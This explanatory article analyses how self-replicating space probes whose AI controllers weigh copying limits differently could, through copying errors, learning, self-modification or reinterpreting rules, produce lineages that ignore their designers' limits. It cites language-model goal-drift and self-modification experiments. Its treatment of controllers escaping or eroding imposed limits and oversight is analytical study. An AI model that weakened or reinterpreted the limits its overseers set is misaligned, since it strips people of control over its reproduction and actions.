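# Natural selection among self-replicating probes whose controllers value copying limits differently

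## Probes, controllers and limits on copying

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds, such as the rock and metal of an asteroid. Astronomers and engineers have discussed such probes since around 1980 as an inexpensive way to explore the Galaxy. A civilisation pays for the first few, which travel to nearby stars and build copies that travel on and do the same. Their numbers grow exponentially, so whoever launches them has a reason to want a replication limit, meaning any rule that caps copying. The software that runs a probe may hold that limit as one of its goals. If copies come to differ slightly in how much they value the limit, those that value it less may leave more descendants and, after enough generations, may make up most of the population.

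No one has built a self-replicating probe. In 1980, Robert Freitas produced an early design by adding a self-copying payload to Daedalus, a British study for an unmanned starship. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes the payload as a robotic factory of about 450 tonnes that would grow to full capacity after landing. Excavators and chemical processors would supply materials, robots would assemble the parts, computers would run the work and testers would verify it.

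### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the late 1940s and presented it in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from the puzzle that organisms reproduce without losing complexity and have become more complex over long periods. Yet a machine that makes something would seem to need a complete description of the product and the equipment to carry out that description, so one would expect the product to be simpler than its maker.

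His solution divides the work among several automata. A is a constructor that builds any machine from loose parts in its surroundings, given an instruction that describes the machine. B copies an instruction without carrying it out. C is a control mechanism that makes A build the machine, makes B copy the instruction, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. The three together are called D. When D is given an instruction that describes D, the resulting machine reproduces by building another D and inserting a copy of the instruction into it. This is not circular, because D exists before anyone adds the description of it.

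A carries out the instruction, while B only copies it, and this explains which changes a probe passes on. If a micrometeorite bends a probe's drilling arm, the probe's offspring will still have straight arms, because A builds them from the instruction, which still specifies a straight arm. If a cosmic ray instead alters the instruction so that it specifies a bent arm, B copies the altered entry as faithfully as it would have copied the original, A builds the next probe with a bent arm, and the defect passes down the whole lineage (a probe together with all its descendants).

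Von Neumann expected most alterations of this kind to be lethal because they would damage the machinery of reproduction. He described an exception in which a replicator carries instructions for a further device, F, in addition to those for A, B and C. An alteration to the F instructions leaves the copying machinery intact, so the machine keeps reproducing and makes a changed device, F′, along with each copy. The history *From Idea to Reality* calls a self-reproducing machine that can also make other things a "maker-replicator" and traces the idea to von Neumann's work. A probe would be a maker-replicator, with its telescopes, engines and computers among the things it makes.

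### The controller

Von Neumann's C runs a fixed sequence of steps. A probe at another star needs more than that, because an answer from home would take years to arrive. Ellery argues that interstellar flight requires full autonomy, with enough onboard intelligence to plan, make decisions and even form hypotheses. A probe's controller is the software mind that decides what the probe does, including whether it copies itself. A controller has goals in the sense that it ranks possible outcomes and acts to bring about the ones it ranks higher. Von Neumann did not discuss goals, but in his scheme they would naturally belong in F. A probe whose controller has slightly different goals can still mine, build and copy itself.

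A self-modifying controller can rewrite its own program or design its successor's. Limited versions already exist in software. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists several systems that rewrite the code organising their own work, though they still rely on outside tests to establish whether a change was an improvement. Ellery argues that a replicator can exceed its programming only if it can inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, and that designers can block all of this by, for instance, storing the program in read-only form. Von Neumann's non-lethal mutant suggests that this condition is too strict, because a copying error in the right place could change a controller's goals without the controller redesigning anything. Ellery's separate defence against such errors is error-correcting codes that detect and repair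 altered descriptions.

### Three kinds of limit

A quota per probe limits how many copies each probe may make in its working life. If the quota is *q*, generation *n* contains at most *qⁿ* probes. A quota of two or more slows growth but does not end it, since even a quota of two permits about a million probes in the twentieth generation alone.

A generation counter is a number that every probe carries. Each copy receives its parent's number minus one, and a probe whose number is zero makes no copies. Ellery proposes a limit on the number of replications under the name "Hayflick limit", after the ceiling on how often a human cell can divide. On its own a counter puts no bound on how many copies a single probe makes, so it needs a quota beside it. With a quota *q* and a counter that starts at *G*, one founder can give rise to at most

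1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ᴳ

probes, itself included. Ellery estimates that filling the Galaxy would take about 24 generations. For *G* = 24 the ceiling is about 34 million probes with a quota of two and about 424 billion with a quota of three, which is as many as the Galaxy has stars on the higher estimates. A small change in the quota therefore matters a great deal. The counter also has a weakness that follows from von Neumann's scheme. A copier that duplicates everything exactly would hand the child its parent's number unchanged. Some additional step has to lower the number, and if that step fails in one probe, its lineage has no last generation.

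A cap per star system allows a probe to copy itself only while fewer than *K* probes are present around a star, so the total can never exceed *K* times the number of stars reached. The physicist Gerard O'Neill imagined a version with *K* equal to one in 1981. Each of his "Replicators" switched on a beacon when it arrived at a star, and before copying itself it checked whether a neighbouring system already had an occupant. Unlike a quota, which depends only on a probe's own record, a cap depends on what the probe can observe of other probes.

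Designers can try to keep any of these limits through external enforcement, which works from outside the controller's goals. Examples are a lock on the factory, a visiting inspector, and Ellery's read-only program. Goal-level enforcement means making the controller itself want the limit kept, so that it would decline to make a forbidden copy even if the factory were unlocked. Such a controller might also protect the limit in ways its designers had not planned, for example by checking its offspring for defects. The drawback is that wanting the limit kept becomes another inherited trait. A limit-keeping lineage has controllers that obey the limit, and if the trait weakens far enough in a copy, a limit-ignoring lineage begins.

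### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection occurs wherever members of a population differ in some trait (variation), offspring resemble their parents in that trait (inheritance), and the trait affects how many offspring an individual leaves (differential reproduction). These conditions do not require DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) cites the biologist George Williams, who in 1966 defined a gene as any hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information changes on its own. Richard Dawkins later used the word "replicator" for "anything in the universe of which copies are made".

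Probes vary if two controllers in the same population give their quota different weights. A copy inherits its parent's weighting because the copier duplicates the description of the controller. Reproduction differs if the controller that gives the quota less weight makes a third copy where the other stops at two. The fitness of a type of probe is the average number of successful copies each probe leaves per generation, written *m* for limit-keepers and *M* for limit-ignorers. The selection coefficient, *s* = *M*/*m* − 1, is the proportional advantage of limit-ignorers. If limit-keepers average 2 copies and limit-ignorers 2.2, then *s* is 0.1.

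Williams's definition also requires selection to act faster than copying errors change the trait. If copying scrambled the weight that half the probes gave to the limit, a ten per cent advantage would have little time to accumulate before the trait was lost. Accurate copying makes altered goals rarer, but it also preserves any that do occur, which is why Dawkins counted copying fidelity, along with longevity and fecundity, among the basic properties of a replicator.

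Of the three conditions for natural selection, inheritance is the hardest to dispute, because a probe reproduces by passing on a description of itself. Variation is open to dispute, because engineers might suppress nearly all of it. Differential reproduction is also open to dispute. Where a shortage of material already keeps every probe below the quota, probes whose controllers care less about the quota make no extra copies.

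### Tipler, Sagan and Newman

The concern that probes might escape their limits on copying arose from a debate about whether extraterrestrials exist. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980, and again in a shorter paper, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981), that the absence of alien probes in the solar system shows that no species able to build them has ever existed. He reasoned that any species with the technology would build self-replicating probes, because they are the cheapest way to explore, and that the probes would fill the Galaxy quickly. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) collects estimates of between 4 million and 300 million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age of over ten billion years. A single such species at any point in the past would therefore have been enough to bring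 probes here.

*Physics Today* printed readers' responses in March 1982 under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. The astronomer Frank Drake thought that nobody would pay for a mission whose return was so far off, and Tipler answered that a slow probe might cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars. The physicist Gregory Benford objected that the machines would mutate, because no template guarantees perfect reproduction and cosmic rays would keep altering them. They could "change their motivations" and compete with their makers for raw materials. He expected a prudent society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), which is in effect a limit on replication set by distance.

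The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman made the best-known version of this objection in 1983. According to Wiley, they held that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the machines to destroy their makers' home world or to override any reasonable limit on their reproduction and convert all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. Tipler had acknowledged this danger in 1980. According to Wiley, he proposed building restrictions so deeply into the machines that a mutated copy would not work. Wiley sides with Tipler, arguing that engineers can copy information far more reliably than cells do.

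Later authors have mostly agreed that fear of mutation does not explain the absence of probes. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) finds parts of Wiley's case overstated but accepts that the danger would not deter every civilisation. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) goes further and argues that faithful copying prevents errors from accumulating.

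Sagan and Newman's explanation for the missing probes required every civilisation to be deterred from building them, so Tipler needed only one exception. Sagan and Newman could be wrong about the prudence of aliens and still be right about how the probes would behave. If a reckless civilisation launched probes anyway, mutation and selection would affect them as they would any others.

### Wanting copies and minding limits

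According to Wiley's summary, Sagan and Newman feared a mutation that "permits and motivates" probes to override their limits. "Permits" describes a controller coming to value the limit less, while "motivates" describes a separate change, in which it comes to value replication for its own sake. Philosophers would say that replication then has terminal value for the controller, whereas before it had only instrumental value, as a means to something else, such as a survey of the stars.

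An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose each probe has a quota of two copies, and one more copy is worth +5 to the mission while there are stars left to survey but −1 once the survey is finished, because the copy then only wastes material. Let *a* be the value the controller places on a copy for its own sake, and *b* the penalty it attaches to breaking the quota. The controller makes a copy whenever the mission value plus *a*, minus *b* if the copy would break the quota, is positive.

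| Controller | *a* | *b* | Third copy, stars remaining | Second copy, survey finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8 | No (5 − 8 = −3) | No (−1) |
| Values the limit less | 0 | 4 | Yes (5 − 4 = +1) | No (−1) |
| Values copying for its own sake | 4 | 8 | Yes (5 + 4 − 8 = +1) | Yes (−1 + 4 = +3) |

While there are still stars to survey, the two altered controllers behave identically. Both make the third copy that the original declines, and both gain the same advantage over it, because selection depends on the number of copies, whatever the motive for making them. Once the survey is finished, the controller that only cares less about the limit stops copying, because more copies no longer serve any of its goals. The controller that values copying continues up to its quota.

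Selection for weaker limits on copying could begin more easily than selection for valuing replication for its own sake. A probe on a mission already has an instrumental reason to make more copies, and only the limit holds it back. Weakening the limit slightly is therefore enough to raise its fitness, even if the probe does not value replication itself. Evidence that selection would favour weaker limits is thus not evidence that probes would come to value replication itself, and an argument against the second outcome does not rule out the first.

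If one controller gives its copying quota slightly less weight than its siblings do, does selection amplify the difference until that controller's descendants dominate the population? Does making the limit one of the controller's own goals change this outcome, or only delay it?

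## How copies come to differ in their goals

Selection can act on the copying limit only if some controllers value it less than their siblings do. Benford, Sagan and Newman all had copying errors in mind as the source of this difference, and engineers know a good deal about preventing those. A controller can also change through radiation damage, learning, rewriting its own program, or coming to understand an old goal in a new way. All of these changes contribute to the escape rate, *u*, the chance that a copy of a limit-keeping probe is limit-ignoring. Engineers can suppress some of them far better than others, so *u* depends mostly on the source they control least.

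### Copying errors and radiation damage

If a controller's description were a trillion (10¹²) bits long, and each bit had a one in a billion (10⁻⁹) chance of being copied wrongly, each new probe would start with about a thousand wrong bits. The length is an invented figure. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), a study of how to control self-replicating machines on the Moon, describes the error rate as routinely achievable in space systems.

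The simplest remedy is to store the description several times and use the majority value for each bit. With three copies, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies have it wrong, which has a probability of about 3*p*², where *p* is the chance of a single error. With five copies, at least three must have it wrong, and the probability is about 10*p*³. The last column of the table uses Wiley's estimate that exploring the whole Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications.

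| Copies stored | Chance that a bit is wrong | Wrong bits per description | Altered descriptions in 100 billion replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | All of them |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000003 | About 300,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | Probably none (expected number 0.001) |

DNA is copied much less accurately. Ellery and Eiben put the error rate for human DNA at about 10⁻⁸ per letter after the cell's proofreading, so a human genome of about 3 billion letters picks up around 30 changes each time it is copied.

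Storing everything five times also uses more material than better codes need for the same protection. A Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can repair any single wrong bit among the seven. A Reed–Solomon code of the kind used on spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in the block. Engineers can also nest one code inside another. As they add more coding, the effort rises roughly in proportion while the error rate falls exponentially, so a much lower error rate is usually practical. Ellery and Eiben would like a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit for a population of up to a million lunar machines. With the invented description length above, that rate would still leave about 100 million altered probes across the Galaxy, so interstellar designers would need at least one more layer of coding.

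A checksum detects damage without repairing it. The parent computes a short number from the whole description and sends it along, and the child recomputes the number before starting work. If the number is 64 bits long, random damage leaves it unchanged in about one in 18 billion billion cases. A child that finds a mismatch shuts itself down. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to make any mutated probe stillborn, as Tipler wanted.

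However, the instructions for running the check are themselves part of the description. If an undetected error disabled the check, later errors in that lineage would go undetected too. Similarly, Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, describes how natural selection among tumour cells favours those that have lost their DNA repair mechanisms. Cancers can also bypass the body's generation counter. Most human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions because telomeres, the caps on their chromosomes, shorten each time, but many cancers switch on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. Ellery concludes that counting mechanisms are vulnerable to this kind of runaway growth. If the parent and the child each ran the check, such a failure would be much less likely, since both checks would have to fail.

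Radiation adds errors between one copying and the next, and a probe may spend centuries in flight. Suppose a probe carries three copies of its trillion-bit description on a 500-year journey, and each bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping each year. If the probe compares the copies only on arrival, the expected number of uncorrectable bits is about 0.75. If it compares and repairs them every year, the expected number falls to 0.0015, because the same bit must then flip in two copies within the same year. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* similarly survives extreme radiation partly by keeping four to ten copies of its genome.

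This arithmetic assumes that errors occur independently. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether artificial general intelligence could keep a set of values in force for millions of years, accepts that assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer, for example, destroys every copy inside. But large events tend to be obvious, and a meteor is far more likely to destroy a probe than to leave it with a working controller that respects quotas less.

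### Errors in the factory

The earlier drilling-arm example assumed that a constructor with a bent arm can still build a straight one. Kowald (2016) disputes this in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* and uses his argument to explain why astronomers have found no alien probes.

Kowald starts with the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so ribosomes make the next generation of ribosomes, and they make mistakes. Mathematical models from the 1970s found that the error rate settles at a steady level if accuracy is above a threshold. Below the threshold, each generation makes worse ribosomes than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Kowald argues that a probe's factory faces the same problem, since its machines cut, weld and weigh with limited precision and then build their own replacements.

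He illustrates the consequence with a toy model. The working condition of a probe in generation *n* is

S(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

where *q* is less than 1. The time it takes to build a copy is

T(*n*) = *k* / (S(*n*) − S_d)

where S_d is the condition below which replication stops altogether. Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, so that each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, S_d at 0.1, and *k* at 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years. By generation 40 a copy takes about 15,000 years to build, and after 45 generations the probes can no longer reproduce. If stars are 5 light years apart and probes travel at one per cent of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The expansion never gets past 225 light years, a distance that error-free probes would cover in 45,000 years.

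Kowald recognises that his model must end in collapse when *q* is below 1. The model has no equivalent of the threshold above which ribosomes are stable, so his case depends on a separate argument that builders would choose to work below the threshold. Very low accuracy makes replication slow because badly made machines work inefficiently. Very high accuracy also makes it slow because inspections take time, good parts get rejected along with bad ones, and the inspection equipment has to be built too. Replication is fastest at some accuracy in between. Kowald argues that this accuracy is below the threshold for avoiding an error catastrophe, and that mortal builders with limited budgets would settle near it because they gain nothing from probes that can reproduce forever.

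Ellery disagrees in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, arguing that several layers of error correction remove any cumulative catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration can maintain manufacturing quality from one generation to the next. The point about measurement and calibration matters more, because Kowald says his errors occur without a single bit changing in the probe's computers. A probe can measure its parts against something that does not wear out, such as the wavelength of light that a given atom emits, instead of relying on the worn machine that made them. Kowald does not claim that an accurate probe is impossible, only that nobody would want to pay for one, but a builder who wanted to explore the whole Galaxy would have a reason to.

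The copying errors Kowald describes mostly don't change a probe's goals. They slow every lineage down, but a damaged factory does not make a controller value its quota less. His trade-off between accuracy and speed still matters for goals, however. Checking a new controller for errors takes time, so a probe that skips some of the checks can launch its copies sooner. If selection favours faster copying, it could also favour probes that check less carefully.

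### Wiley's comparison with the human body

Wiley supports his confidence in engineering by comparing probe replication with cell division in the human body. A body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the 100 billion replications needed to explore the Galaxy, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. Wiley concludes that even if engineers did no better than evolution, the risk that a Galaxy-wide mission would produce a cancer-like lineage should be about one hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

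Arwen Nicholson and Duncan Forgan object in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* that a probe should not be compared with a cell, because it would have a large number of cell-like components along with complex software. If building a probe means making 100,000 parts that can each go wrong as a cell can, Wiley's margin disappears. Kowald writes of millions of components, which would make the mission's risk at least ten times one person's.

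This objection is right about the comparison but probably overstates the danger. Most faulty parts do not affect the next generation, since a cracked pump does not change the description that the probe passes on. Only errors in that description can start a new lineage, and engineers can make those extremely rare. But escape is more serious for probes than Wiley's analogy suggests, because a cancer normally dies with its host, whereas an escaped lineage can keep reproducing as long as it finds material.

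### What a controller learns

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but according to *AGI and Lock-in*, it does not protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly. A controller that acts in the world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its goals are stored in a separate, clearly labelled part of its program, learning may not change them. But if its values are spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, as human values seem to be, a probe that learns to mine ice more efficiently might also come to weigh its copying quota slightly differently.

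A change in a controller's goals provides variation for natural selection only if its copies inherit the change, which depends on what the probe copies. If the probe copies only its stored instructions, as in von Neumann's scheme, a controller that grew careless about a quota of two might make a third copy, but its copies would not inherit the carelessness. They would inherit it if the probe copied its controller's current state, including everything it had learned. Designers have a reason to want this second arrangement, because each new probe would otherwise have to relearn what its parent had learned from a dozen star systems.

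Ellery and Eiben would rather prevent learning altogether. Their lunar machines would run on neural networks whose connection strengths engineers fix before launch. They acknowledge that each network would still need some adjustment, because hardware varies slightly from one machine to the next. An interstellar probe has a much greater need to learn, since Ellery expects it to plan and form hypotheses without help from home.

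Experiments with language models provide some evidence on how goals shift with experience. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news of successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders that favoured the opposite goal, but never an instruction to switch. Drift was the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure, averaged over 20 runs. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

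All four models drifted from their goals to some degree. Agents that began with the goal of maximising profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those that began with cutting emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents emphatically that they had only one goal reduced drift in every case, and the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

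In another part of the experiment, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to another, for example to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the agents had spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted, partly by failing to sell the shares they had bought for it. The researchers call the general danger "intrinsification", in which a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. A probe spends much of its working life making copies in order to carry out a survey, so a similar process could lead its controller to value copying for its own sake, even without any error in its description.

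The experiment shows that this kind of change can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in a probe's controller. The models date from 2024, and their goals were sentences in a prompt. The researchers also chose pressures that worked against those goals. They found that drift accompanied a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the run, which may be a weakness of that kind of model. Restarting the agent would have cleared the drift, since the stored model had not changed.

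A population's values can also shift when few individuals appear to drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulations in which language models played people with assigned values and talked to one another repeatedly. On a strict measure, only 1.9 per cent of the simulated people changed their values when GPT-4o played them, and 6.4 per cent did when a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, played them. Yet the overall distribution of values moved away from the one the researchers had intended, and people who started out balanced often became more concerned with survival. The drift measure used each person's first two conversations as the starting point, so it missed any gap that had already opened between those conversations and the assigned values. An inspector who judged a new probe only by comparing its later behaviour with its earlier behaviour would likewise miss a copy that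 started out wrong, because it would appear stable.

### Changes a controller makes on purpose

A self-modifying controller can change its goals directly or as a side effect of improving something else. Once it has saved the new program, error-correcting codes computed from that program preserve the change by repairing any bit that flips back to its old value. A checksum computed from the new program will also match.

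The more often a controller modifies itself, the more likely its goal is to change. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, quotes an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a system which does not prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong over a billion successive modifications, because each one has its own chance of failure. If that chance is ε, the probability that the original goal survives *n* modifications is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, a controller that makes 1,000 changes to itself between one copy and the next has about a 0.1 per cent chance per generation of altering its goal. Even if only one in a thousand altered goals were a weaker limit, *u* would be about one in a million per copy. That is far higher than the 10⁻¹⁴ chance of a wrong bit anywhere in the description with fivefold storage in the earlier example.

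*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when a system edits itself. It reports 54 runs in which six language models repeatedly revised their own prompts. In most of each model's runs, the stated values included honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these persisted through more than 100 modifications. No model came to favour deception or harm. This is mildly reassuring, but the study measured what the models wrote about their values, not how they behaved. In a blind comparison, a judge could not tell GPT-4o's revised prompts from their predecessors, so some of the stability may mean only that the revisions did very little.

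*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) measured the performance of coding agents with different sets of values, such as openness or conservation, as they improved their solutions to programming problems over many rounds. The range of the six groups' average final scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed as when the agents could edit them. Agents that started with openness did worse when they could edit their values, and those that started with conservation did better. If probes behaved like this, self-modification would reduce the differences between lineages, leaving less variation for selection to act on. The copying limit might still not survive, since controllers could all converge on the same weaker version of it.

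The third experiment, in *Layered Mutability* (2026), tested whether a change to an agent can be undone. Researchers edited an agent's description of itself, gave it a set of stored memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's answers did not return to what they had been. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the answers after the restoration were further from those of an unedited agent than the answers after the edit alone (0.145 against 0.130 on a measure of difference in meaning). The memories may have kept influencing the answers after the edit was removed. The experiment measured differences in wording and meaning, so it does not show that the agent's goals had changed, but it suggests that designers could not rely on a read-only statement of the copying limit if the rest of the controller's memory could still change.

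In all three experiments, the text that guided the model changed but the underlying model did not, which may account for much of the stability. A controller that could rewrite its whole program would have no such fixed part.

### The same goal in a changed picture of the world

A controller may also act differently on the same goal because it has revised its ideas about the things the goal refers to. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this as an especially difficult case of drift. Writers on AI call it an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means a system's account of what exists.

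A quota such as "make no more than two copies of yourself" can become ambiguous over time. At launch, the controller might think of a copy as a complete spacecraft. After several centuries, it might find that it can work faster by building a mining craft and a separate construction craft, neither of which can reproduce alone. It would then have to decide whether it has made one copy, two or none. It might also replace its own worn parts until nothing original remains and conclude that it is a new probe with a fresh quota. If it ran a second controller on the same hardware, it would have to decide whether software counts as a copy. Under a cap per star system, it can be similarly unclear what counts as a star system, for example when two stars orbit each other at a great distance or when a planet drifts between the stars with no sun.

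The quota itself is unchanged in all of these cases, and the controller may believe that it is obeying. Two probes with identical descriptions could interpret the quota differently because they faced the question in different circumstances. If they pass on their interpretations, the lineage with the more permissive one will make more copies. A system that compares descriptions bit by bit would detect no error in this process.

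*AGI and Lock-in* proposes some ways to tell drift from a reasonable response to new information. One is to give an earlier, less informed version of the system a fair summary of what the later version wants, and see whether the earlier version is confident that the later one has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. Another is to present the same arguments to several copies in different orders. If the order changes the verdict, the verdict depends on something other than the original goal. A cautious system that could not settle a question might choose a safe but inferior option, and might even avoid lines of thought that cause trouble. For a probe, the safe option would be not to build something when it was unclear whether it counted as a copy.

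### Whether a controller could guard its own goals

A controller normally has a reason to protect its goal from change. Tomasik cites computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books and would go to great lengths to avoid being altered to enjoy burning them. Tomasik also compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around long enough may fall in, and it will then stay there unless something knocks it out.

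Wiley expects probes to use this ability on their offspring, since a highly intelligent machine "should easily recognize when one of its offspring is severely and harmfully abnormal". Smaller changes are harder to catch. In the earlier example, the controller attaches a penalty of 8 to breaking its quota and gains 5 from a third copy, so it declines to make one. If every parent accepts a child whose penalty is up to 5 per cent lower than its own, and each generation drifts by that full amount, the penalty after ten generations is 8 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 4.8. The controller now makes the third copy, although no child differed much from its parent. If every parent had instead applied the 5 per cent limit to the original design, the penalty could never have fallen below 7.6. This is a worst case, because drift would rarely go the same way every time, but it shows why a lineage needs a fixed standard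 to check against.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes a stored original mind as such a standard. A digital mind, unlike a human one, can be stored whole and restarted centuries later in exactly its original state. An institution that wanted to keep its goals could wake the original whenever a difficult question arose, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also wake many copies, brief each one differently and take a majority vote, which would remove effectively random drift. It could regularly reset its working systems to a state it had already tested. The essay concludes that an institution could more likely than not eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but concedes that it cannot rule out every source of drift.

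Tomasik is more doubtful, though he calls the question unclear and says there may be clever solutions. One reason is that an advanced system may have no single place where its goals are written down. Brains contain many competing impulses, and he quotes the economist Robin Hanson's observation that many parts of a large complex system end up influencing what it does. Storing the whole mind answers much of this worry, because a designer can preserve a mind without finding the goal inside it. Tomasik's other reasons are harder to answer. Software is much easier to edit than a brain, so without strong precautions machine goals might change faster than human ones. A less capable system may also be unable to judge whether a more capable successor shares its goals. The stored original would face this problem whenever a much improved descendant asked for its approval. Competition might add to the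 difficulty by pushing systems to improve themselves quickly at the expense of reliability.

*AGI and Lock-in* mostly has in mind a dominant institution that can supervise its own systems and act slowly. A probe is alone, and light takes years to reach its nearest neighbour. It could carry the original mind, but the working controller would have to choose to wake it, and a controller that had drifted might see no need. Designers could instead build a factory that will not run without the original's consent, which would be external enforcement. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that separate parts of a system are more likely to acquire slightly different values if each maintains its own version, as probes scattered among the stars normally would. It also expects values to be more stable if systems are equally good at pursuing their instrumental goals whatever they ultimately want, since no set of values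 would then outcompete another. A copying limit breaks that condition wherever it restrains a probe.

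## How a small difference in copying grows across generations

Suppose that one probe in a million has come to ignore its replication limit, whether through a copying error, through learning or by rewriting its own program. Suppose also that every later copy inherits its parent's type exactly. Limit-keepers leave *m* successful copies each and limit-ignorers leave *M*. If generation *n* contains K(*n*) limit-keepers and I(*n*) limit-ignorers, the next generation contains

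K(*n* + 1) = *m* × K(*n*) and I(*n* + 1) = *M* × I(*n*).

Let R be the ratio of limit-ignorers to limit-keepers. Dividing one equation by the other gives

R(*n* + 1) = (*M*/*m*) × R(*n*) = (1 + *s*) × R(*n*),

so after *n* generations

R(*n*) = R(0) × (1 + *s*)ⁿ.

If one type of probe leaves 1 + *s* times as many copies per generation as the other, the ratio R of the first type to the second grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, whether the total population is growing or shrinking. The two types become equally common after ln(1/R(0)) / ln(1 + *s*) generations, where R(0) is the starting ratio. If R(0) is one in a million, this takes 13.8 / ln(1 + *s*) generations.

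The table counts each generation as 1,000 years, which is about what Kowald's figures for travel and building imply for an early probe. The last column uses Ellery's estimate that filling the Galaxy takes about 24 generations.

| *s* | Generations from one in a million to parity | Years | Growth of the ratio in 24 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,390 | 1.4 million | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | 145 | 145,000 | 10 times |
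| 1 | 20 | 20,000 | 17 million times |

A ten per cent copying advantage would raise the share of probes that ignore copying limits only from one in a million to about one in 100,000 by the time probes had filled the Galaxy. Their later success would depend on whether probes kept reproducing after that and on how their spatial distribution affected competition.

Most of the process would be hard to notice, because at *s* = 0.1 limit-ignorers make up less than one per cent of the population for the first 97 of the 145 generations. They then take about 48 generations to grow from one per cent to half, and another 48 to reach 99 per cent.

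Limit-ignorers can also gain by copying sooner instead of making more copies. Suppose both types leave two copies per generation, but limit-ignorers skip some inspections and complete a generation in 900 years instead of 1,000. In 1,000 years the limit-keepers double, while the limit-ignorers multiply by 2^(1000/900), or about 2.16. The shorter generation has nearly the same effect as an *s* of 0.08.

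### The risk of early extinction

These equations treat the number of probes as a continuous quantity, but a new type begins as a single probe, and a meteor may destroy it before it copies itself. A short calculation gives the chance that the new type survives this early period.

Take a population of steady size, in which the average limit-keeper leaves one successful copy and the average limit-ignorer leaves 1 + *s*. Suppose the actual number varies from probe to probe according to a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many independent opportunities each have a small chance of success. Let π be the chance that the founder's lineage never dies out. The lineage dies out only if every copy the founder makes starts a lineage that dies out, and for a Poisson distribution this condition becomes

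1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π).

Take logarithms of both sides. For small π, ln(1 − π) is approximately −π − π²/2, so

π + π²/2 ≈ π + *s*π,

which gives π ≈ 2*s*.

With an advantage *s* of 1 per cent, a new limit-ignorer has about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage, so on average about 50 would have to appear before one succeeded. The exact equation gives a chance of 18 per cent at *s* = 0.1 and 80 per cent at *s* = 1. The chance is higher if the number of copies varies less than a Poisson distribution implies, because it is approximately 2*s* divided by the variance. A type with no advantage can still take over a population of steady size by luck, but a single probe among a million has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

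Bad luck is much less likely to end a new lineage during an expansion. If limit-keepers average two copies and limit-ignorers 2.2, the same kind of calculation gives a limit-keeper about an 80 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage and a limit-ignorer about 84 per cent. Designers could therefore expect rare escapes to mostly die out by themselves in a settled population, but not in a growing one.

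### How each kind of limit sets the advantage

The selection coefficient depends on how often the limit prevents a copy that a probe would otherwise make. In an invented population with a copying quota, half the probes find enough material for one copy, 30 per cent find enough for two and 20 per cent find enough for three. Probes that ignore the quota use all the material they find and average 1.7 copies.

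| Quota | Copies per limit-keeper | *s* | Generations from one in a million to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 26 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 110 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0 | Never |

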